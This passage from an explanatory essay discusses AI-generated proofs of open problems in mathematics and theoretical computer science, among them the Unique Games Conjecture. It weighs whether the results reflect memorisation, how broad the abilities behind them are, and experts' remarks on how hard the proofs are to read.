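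Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, published the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike the codes researchers in the field had been using. Another result settled a question about quantum computing that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. A third gave a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely different approach from earlier work.

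Recall can't explain this, because the training data contained no proof to remember. Practice with a question format, such as MMLU's lettered options, can't explain it either. In this sense, an open problem is an ideal held-out test. Human work did bring some of the results within reach. Aaronson notes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of them, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. But mathematicians always build on earlier work, and nobody calls their theorems memorised because of it.

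The proofs are weaker evidence about breadth. They range across mathematics and theoretical computer science, from counting matchings in networks to the physics of quantum materials, so a narrow trick for one type of problem can't explain them. But all the problems are precisely stated, and in mathematics a program can often check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning works best under those conditions, so if the contingent explanation is right, the most dramatic results should appear there. A model could in principle be as strong at mathematics as AlphaGo was at Go and still be ordinary in other fields.

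That comparison probably goes too far, because mathematics draws on far more varied ideas than Go does, and training on it has improved programming and science in several experiments. To measure the breadth of its abilities, someone would have to test the model that found these proofs on unfamiliar tasks without mathematics, ideally ones that no program can score. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is one hint that those abilities are uneven. According to Moshkovitz, the proof's citations are often irrelevant, it relies on earlier results without explaining why they apply, and the writing is so bad that "it's impossible to read it without AI help".
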